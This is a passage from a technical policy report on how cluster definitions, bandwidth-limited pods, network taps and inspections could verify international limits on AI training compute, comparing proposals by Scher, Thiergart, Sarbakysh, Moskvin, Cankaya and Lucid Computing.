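| Definition | Status | 4-bit, slow link | 4-bit, fast link | 8-bit, slow link | 8-bit, fast link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | revoked January 2025 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Commerce proposal | never completed | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
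| SB 1047 | vetoed September 2024 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Export-control supercomputer | kept in 2023 revision | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Scher and colleagues | proposal | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Data-centre permit order | signed July 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*The supercomputer definition uses 32-bit and 64-bit speeds, so the 4-bit and 8-bit columns make no difference to it.*

The same hardware can count as zero, one or two clusters, depending on the link between buildings and the arithmetic precision used to measure speed. Under SB 1047 and the Commerce proposal, a better link raises the count from zero to one in 8-bit arithmetic but lowers it from two to one in 4-bit arithmetic. In the 4-bit case, an agreement that capped the number of clusters would reward the company for connecting its buildings, which is undesirable. It would make more sense to limit or report the total computing speed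 inside each boundary.

If the link between the buildings ran at 200 Gb/s, SB 1047 would count them as one cluster, while the Commerce proposal would count each building separately. Measured in 8-bit arithmetic, the company would then have one reportable cluster under SB 1047 and nothing to report under the Commerce proposal.

Neither number marks the point at which joint training becomes possible. If each building trained a copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, exchanging gradients over even a 300 Gb/s link would take 36 seconds after every 10-second step. Ordinary data parallelism would need roughly 20 Tb/s. If the buildings instead exchanged 4-bit updates every 24 steps, they would need only about 11 Gb/s, which the slower link could almost provide. Exchanging updates every 27 steps would fit within its capacity. Reinforcement learning would need even less bandwidth.

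The thresholds of 100 and 300 Gbit/s are thus too low to identify sites that can do conventional pretraining together, and too high to rule out reinforcement learning or low-communication pretraining across sites. Even the 25 Gbit/s threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues would miss both methods if the draft did not also test whether the chips are working together. Reinforcement learning across sites linked below these thresholds is already practical, but low-communication pretraining is still unproven at the largest scale.

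### Whether any rule counts domains

None of these texts uses the scale-up domain as its unit, although some come close. The 2022 export threshold came closest because it measured the links that connect chips into a domain. But it applied to each chip, so an A100 was controlled whether it was in an eight-chip server or on its own.

Scher and colleagues' examples of covered clusters include a GB200 NVL72 and a group of 32 TPUs, each a single domain, and three H100 servers, which are three domains. All three examples qualify because they have enough computing speed. The bandwidth test also treats NVLink and Ethernet alike, because the NVLink cables between a rack's trays carry data between separate chassis, as Ethernet does.

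Definitions based on link speed refer to "data center networking", and it is uncertain whether that includes NVLink or the links inside a TPU pod. On a narrow reading, a superpod whose host machines had only slow Ethernet connections would not be a cluster, even though its 9,600 chips shared the fastest network on the site. Legislators presumably did not intend this gap. When they wrote the definitions, the largest NVIDIA domain in wide use was a single server, so a rule about connections between machines could safely ignore the links inside each one.

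Building B is also one domain and, in 4-bit arithmetic, one cluster under the executive order, but the two coincide only because of its size. If a law applied the same threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second to each domain, it would cover Building B but none of the 40 racks in Building A. Yet at 40% utilisation Building A could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, only five days later than Building B.

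## Checking a domain's boundary and limiting traffic across it

In the first of the two imaginary buildings, Building A, an inspector would find copper cables joining the GPUs and each of the 40 Vera Rubin domains ending at its own cabinet. In Building B, one domain covers about 150 racks, assuming each rack still holds 64 chips as in TPU v4. Optical fibres leave every rack, and the domain ends where the fibres to its optical switches end.

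### What an inspector can see and count

An inspector could count Building A's 720 compute trays and 360 switch trays from the aisle. Checking the cables takes more care, because fibre leaves every NVL72 to connect the adapters in its compute trays to the slower network outside. Fibre leaving the switch trays could instead carry NVLink to another rack, as it appears to do in the NVL576 prototype. If the inspector finds no high-speed cable running from the switch trays to another rack, they can conclude that no NVLink domain in the room is larger than 72 GPUs.

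In Building B, fibres of the pod's fast network and of the ordinary data-centre network leave the same racks, so an inspector has to follow a fibre to its far end to learn which network it serves. Fibres of the fast network end at optical circuit switches, and those of the ordinary network end at ordinary data switches. If each rack had 96 outward links, as in TPU v4, the pod would have 14,400, so inspectors would probably trace a sample.

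Serial numbers tie the chips to the ledger, but the chips sit inside the trays, and opening a tray usually means stopping its GPUs. Sampling helps here too. If 5% of Building A's 720 compute trays held chips that differed from the declaration, a random check of *n* trays would miss all of them with a probability of about 0.95ⁿ. Checking 60 trays would therefore give about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

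Software could report serial numbers without anyone opening a tray, but inspectors would need a reason to trust it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists remotely proving which chips belong to the same cluster as an unsolved problem, especially when one machine consists of separate boxes or mixes several kinds of chip. An NVL72 arguably consists of separate boxes, since its GPUs are in 18 trays.

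| What the inspector examines | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | roughly how much hardware is present | the number of domains, from 1 to 32 in some racks |
| Switch trays | that a fast network is installed | the domain's size, since it survives a missing tray |
| Copper spine | which trays can share a fast network | the type of network, since similar spines carry Ethernet |
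| Optical links | where a domain could extend | which network a fibre serves, until someone traces it |
| Serial numbers | which chips are present, and of what type | how the chips connect |
| Partition and slice records | how the operator says it divides the domain | whether the record is true, and for how long |

The last row covers everything that leaves no physical mark. NVLink partitions and TPU slices exist only in software, so a rack divided into nine partitions looks the same as an undivided one. An inspector could check a partition record by having the operator time transfers between pairs of chips, because two Rubin GPUs in the same partition can exchange data several times as fast as two in different partitions. The test would show only how the rack was partitioned at that moment.

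Even a perfect map of the domains would help little in estimating the size of a training run, because the network outside a domain is fast enough for a run to span hundreds of them. Several researchers have therefore proposed slowing that network around small groups of chips, called bandwidth-limited pods, enough that the edge of a group would limit the size of a run.

### Traffic in training and in inference

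The proposals depend on the difference in traffic between training and inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Copies of a model in training have to exchange gradients at each step, while copies that only answer requests don't need to communicate with each other and just receive some text and send some back.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates the traffic for training and inference with Llama 3.1 405B on groups of 128 H100s. Scher is also an author of the draft treaty with the 16-chip threshold. In training, the gradients take up 812 GB and a step lasts about 6.2 seconds, so each group must send and receive 131 GB/s to keep pace. For inference, the paper assumes that the group spends all its time reading input, which chips do faster than they write output. The group then reads 40,000 tokens a second (5,000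 for every 16 GPUs). The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so each token can be encoded in 17 bits and the incoming text needs only 85 KB/s. Training needs about 1.5 million times as much.

That estimate counts bare tokens, but commercial services send tokens wrapped in formatting. Cankaya, who designs monitoring equipment for AI data centres, estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a typical service adds about 250 bytes of formatting to each output token, more than a hundred times the size of the token itself. For 256 GPUs producing 385,000 tokens a second, the total is 96 MB/s. The gap between training and inference traffic remains very wide, but a limit based on bare tokens would stop such a service unless the operator added the formatting outside the pod.

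*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) gives a similar estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and traffic measurements for smaller models. The table compares the figures.

| Source | Group of chips | Training, each way | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, estimate | 128 H100s | 131 GB/s | 85 KB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, estimate | 72 GPUs | 134 GB/s | 1.4 MB/s |
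| Cankaya, estimate with formatting | 256 GPUs | – | 96 MB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, measurement | 2 A100s | 2 to 3 GB/s | about 10 kB/s |

### Fixed sets and limits added later

Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the idea to a 2024 paper on export controls by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation. They called it a "fixed set", a small number of chips with fast links to each other that an owner can't easily network with other chips. The maker would build in this restriction to keep buyers from assembling a supercomputer out of many chips that are harmless individually.

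According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), export controls depend on someone being able to stop a restricted buyer from combining many slower chips, but provide no means of doing so. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists selling chips in fixed sets as one way to enforce rules on exported hardware. No maker appears to sell AI chips this way yet. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* describes limiting how owners can combine chips as an unsolved problem, and suggests that designers might build on existing security chips or might need new hardware.

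A fixed set also does nothing about the millions of chips already in data centres. Scher and Thiergart proposed limiting those chips by changing the network equipment around them. Each pod would have about 128 chips, joined to each other at 400 Gb/s or more. All traffic in or out would pass through special equipment with a physical switch that sets the speed to either normal or about 1 Mb/s. Inspectors could check the switch's position in person or by camera without learning anything about the model, its data or the code. They would also have to monitor the supply of network equipment and make sure that a pod has no other way to communicate.

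A fixed set needs no visits once the chips are sold, but it is permanent. The switch works on existing hardware, and the parties can adjust it if they later decide that large training runs are safe. However, a government that wanted to leave the agreement could reverse it just as quickly.

To choose the speed limit, Scher and Thiergart started with the needs of low-communication training. They assumed that pods could exchange updates 100 times less often than in ordinary training, compress each update 100-fold, and keep computing during the exchange. Training Llama 3.1 405B would then require exchanging 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s in each direction. A limit of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) would slow even that run about 100-fold and still leave room for the 85 KB/s of inference traffic.

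Scher and Thiergart also checked pipeline parallelism between pods. If a model represents each token as 5,000 16-bit numbers, a 125 KB/s link can carry 12.5 tokens a second. They allowed a further 100-fold improvement from compression and similar methods, which gives 1,250 tokens a second, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's run.

Scher and Thiergart call these numbers illustrative and rate the mechanism as highly feasible within two years. However, their inference figure leaves little room for higher traffic. Cankaya's estimate for a formatted text service works out to 48 MB/s for 128 GPUs, nearly 400 times the proposed limit.

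### The test of July 2026

Sarbakysh and Moskvin did this work under Scher's supervision in a research training programme and published it on 30 July 2026. They rented two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, and connected them by 100 Gb/s Ethernet. Inside each server, the GPUs communicated at about 32 GB/s over PCIe, without NVLink. A small program on each server reported the traffic every 15 seconds to a central database, which raised an alarm if the traffic stayed too high.

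For the forbidden activity, they trained Llama 3.1 8B and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion parameters, each for 400 steps on all four GPUs. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s in both cases. They had divided each model's parameters among all four GPUs, so the servers exchanged parameters as well as gradients. Keeping a full copy of the model in each server would have required somewhat less traffic, but the difference is tiny compared with the gap they were measuring.

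Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran three kinds of inference as the permitted activity. Llama 2 70B answered written questions on one server, with traffic of about 10 kB/s. Stable Diffusion XL generated images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, with traffic bursts of about 700 kB/s. A video generator produced five-second clips, which took so much computing that the server sent data only occasionally. All three stayed below 1 MB/s, the limit the researchers proposed. They describe image traffic as roughly ten times smaller than training traffic, but in their measurements it was around 3,000 times smaller.

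The lowest figure comes from the comparison between text and images, in which the server was lightly loaded, with one request every two seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 MB/s for a busy 72-GPU rack, which is above the limit they propose for two servers. Production pods would therefore need a limit matched to their size.

They then tried to train below the limit using the low-communication method DiLoCo. Each server trained its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B and synchronised with the other every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each synchronisation still caused a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s, at least 150 times the limit, which set off the alarm. If the limit had capped the speed instead of triggering an alarm, sending 100 GB would have taken 28 hours. The run without DiLoCo needed about an hour and a half to send its 10 TB at the measured 2 GB/s.

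Sarbakysh and Moskvin also set an alarm for volumes above 2 GB an hour, because momentary speeds are noisy. That is an average of 0.56 MB/s, which is stricter than the 1 MB/s limit. A server that generated images continuously at its peak rate would send 2.5 GB in an hour and set off a false alarm.

The experiment shows that training and inference are easy to tell apart at a small scale when nobody tries very hard to disguise one as the other. It doesn't cover models too large for a single server, which may exchange data between servers even during inference. It also leaves out research experiments, scientific simulations and the techniques that large companies use to speed up inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge these gaps and call their one low-communication test naive.

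### From software to hardware

In the July test, the operator's own servers measured and reported the traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that this version is "trivially spoofable", because the operator controls every part of it. They propose it first for voluntary reporting within one country. Between rival states, the limit would need hardware that the operator can't alter.

In 2026 Amodo, an engineering firm, built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of a single tray using a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who give the only account of the prototype found for this report, say that it worked, but not what speeds it enforced or whether anyone tried to defeat it. A limiter on a network card affects only the traffic that passes through that card. In an NVL72, NVLink traffic between trays runs over the copper spine instead, so the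 pod would still be the whole rack, and its total limit would be the sum of the 18 tray limits.

Lucid Computing, a company that works on verifying how operators use chips, plans a rack-sized version. In its *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, the pod is one GB200 NVL72, and a device at its edge caps traffic at 1 Gb/s in each direction, averaged over a minute. Inspectors would look inside the machines at least once and monitor them with cameras and random visits. A separate device would send each customer's request to a random pod, so that pods couldn't use requests to send work to a chosen partner. The company estimates that, under this design, training a model ten times as large as today's largest would need at least 350 times as many GPUs, or 350 times as long. An AI research tool produced the calculation behind the 350 figure, and the company was still planning a working version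 when it published the design.

The table compares the three limits. To make them directly comparable, the last two columns apply each one to GB300 racks training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 10 seconds of computation per step.

| Proposal | Pod | Limit, each way | Per chip | Gradient exchange between racks | Pipeline traffic between two racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 1 Mb/s | 8 kb/s | 8 months | 12 days |
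| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 8 Mb/s (1 MB/s) | 4 Mb/s | 31 days | 36 hours |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200 GPUs | 1 Gb/s | 14 Mb/s | 6 hours | 17 minutes |

*The last two columns give the time to send the data for one training step over a single rack's link.*

Any of these limits would make ordinary training across racks infeasible. But the limits per chip differ by a factor of about 1,800, mainly because the proposals make different allowances for formatting, images and busy servers. To settle on a number, negotiators would need measurements from real inference services, which companies rarely publish.

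### Network taps

A bandwidth limit responds only to how much data passes. A network tap copies the data, or a record of it, so that inspectors can later check what it was. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed taps for every link between a data centre and the outside world. They would work as follows:

1. The tap computes a hash of each message, a short code that changes if any part of the message changes.
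2. The inspectors receive only the hashes and the times, while the operator keeps the messages.
3. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the operator delivers the matching messages to a secure facility that both sides trust.
4. The facility confirms that the messages produce the same hashes, then repeats the declared computation to see whether it gives the recorded output.

The number of checks doesn't need to grow with the traffic. If an operator misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one. A device that splits the light in the fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends out, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built.

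Taps at the edge of a data centre are cheap because little data passes there. Cankaya estimates that about 600 Gb/s crosses the edge of a site with 200,000 GPUs. Equipment to tap 100 times that traffic would cost about $885,000, roughly 0.01% of the price of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Taps on the links between computers and storage would cost 0.3 to 0.5% of the site's price, and taps on the fabric between chips would cost 0.2 to 1.5%.

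Tapping is much harder inside a domain. A splitter can copy the light in a fibre, but copying the signal in a copper cable requires active electronics. Cankaya expects this to require cooperation from the maker of the switches or signal boosters, and at least a year of preparation before manufacture. Optical taps would therefore miss the traffic within an NVL72, which travels over copper. Google's pods connect their racks by fibre, but a pod has more than 9,000 chips, and Cankaya notes that even the largest training runs could take place entirely within a pod, without sending traffic through a tap on the links between pods. Taps at the building's edge would still record the data going in and the finished model coming out.

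A traffic limit slows a forbidden run while it is happening. Cankaya and colleagues point out that taps at the building's edge stop the results of a secret computation from leaving unnoticed but don't directly prevent the computation itself. Taps can also distinguish between two models, which a limit can't, but they require a trusted facility that can handle secret model weights and repeat computations exactly. Lucid Computing presents its traffic limits as an earlier stage that the parties could install while they worked out how to repeat computations.

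### Objections and replies

Doubts about the operator's honesty apply mainly to the software version. Lucid Computing suggests each side could install its own limiter on the same cable, so that the stricter one always applies. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the cable is the pod's only connection, which takes physical access and repeated visits. Progress on stronger hardware is slow. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) cites a recent survey that found hardware for enforcing rules on AI chips exists mostly as policy proposals.

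Loading a model is a more immediate practical problem, because it is permitted but needs more bandwidth than the limit allows. Scher and Thiergart calculate that Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to load at 1 Mb/s. They would let the operator occasionally turn the switch to full speed, for example once every 48 hours. The transfer would take about 16 seconds at 400 Gb/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose loading models from a server that the inspectors trust, which could check each model before passing it on. Both arrangements depend on close control of the exceptions, because the limit does not apply to data moving at full speed.

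The limits also restrict an operator's legitimate work. Scher and Thiergart accept that pods might have to stop generating images and video, or do so only under extra supervision. Under Lucid Computing's design, a pod could only answer requests. Web searches and other tools would run on machines outside the pod, and engineers could no longer test software directly on it or fine-tune a model there. Much of a developer's computing goes into research experiments, which fit neither category.

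It is less clear whether a limit would stop reinforcement learning, because most of its computing is inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave the question open. Sending new parameters to the GPUs that generate attempts would be slow under any of the proposed limits. At 1 Gb/s, sending one copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take three hours. The GPUs that update the model also need fast links to each other. The Beam project used about 1,600 to 2,100 of them, which would fill at least 23 NVL72 racks. On Google's hardware, the chips doing this work could all belong to one pod.

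Scher and Thiergart also worry that if developers came to use most of their computing to generate training data, which is inference, a limit on traffic between pods would not slow most of the work. An agreement would then have to provide for monitoring what the chips generate.

Future training methods may also need less communication. Scher and Thiergart found a 1.5-million-fold gap between gradient and token traffic for ordinary training, but it shrinks to about 150-fold under their assumptions for low-communication training. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, synchronising every 24 steps with 4-bit updates takes about 22 Gb/s, only 22 times the limit in Lucid Computing's design. Scher and Thiergart doubt that new methods will close the gap completely, but they expect the parties to lower the limits as methods improve. A treaty would need a quick procedure for this, like the one in the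 2025 draft for changing the 16-chip threshold.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also consider an operator that accepts a slower run. They think a 100-fold slowdown is prohibitive, and for the largest models it surely is, since a three-month run would take 25 years. Accepting a slower run matters more as an option for small models, but their training may fit within a single pod anyway.

### Training inside a single domain

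Limits on outside traffic don't affect a run that stays within one pod. This is a more serious problem for larger pods, and domains are growing. The table shows the work a single domain could do by itself at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. The 2025 draft treaty would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Domain | Chips | Peak, exaFLOP/s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
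| Pod of H100s, as in Scher and Thiergart | 128 | 0.25 | 114 days | 7.9 × 10²³ |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1.26 | 23 days | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Rubin GPUs in a domain of 1,152 | 1,152 | 20 | 34 hours | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | about 60 | 12 hours | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |

*The third row uses the speed of today's Rubin GPU. NVIDIA associates the NVL1152 with a later chip, which will presumably be faster.*

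A bandwidth limit around a pod of 128 H100s would have kept a three-month run below the draft's threshold. A limit around a Vera Rubin rack would allow a run about a fifth the size of GPT-4's, based on Patel and Nishball's estimate. A TPU 8t pod could do almost nine times GPT-4's computation in 90 days with no outside traffic except the training data and the finished model. That would exceed both the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act and the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's SB 53.

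Memory grows along with speed. Lucid Computing relies partly on a GB200 rack having only a sixtieth of the memory needed to hold a full training copy of a model ten times the size of today's largest. That implies a copy of about 810 TB, which would fit in a TPU 8t pod's 2.1 PB.

The natural response is to make the pod smaller than the domain. Scher and Thiergart wanted pods just large enough for efficient inference. An agreement could set the size in computing speed instead of chips, so that a pod's speed didn't rise with each new chip generation. An operator with NVL72 racks would then have to divide each rack into parts. NVLink partitions are too easy to undo, so inspectors would need a physical change to the spine or the switches. In a TPU pod, they could have the operator remove the fibres between groups of racks, which is easier to check than the position of a mirror.

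Both changes would take away the large domain that the customer paid for, which is useful for inference as well as training. Google designed the TPU 8i, which has up to 1,152 chips in a pod, specifically for inference. When Scher and Thiergart suggested 128 chips in 2024, they could assume that a pod big enough for efficient inference was far too small for a large training run. A pod of 1,152 current chips is big enough for both.
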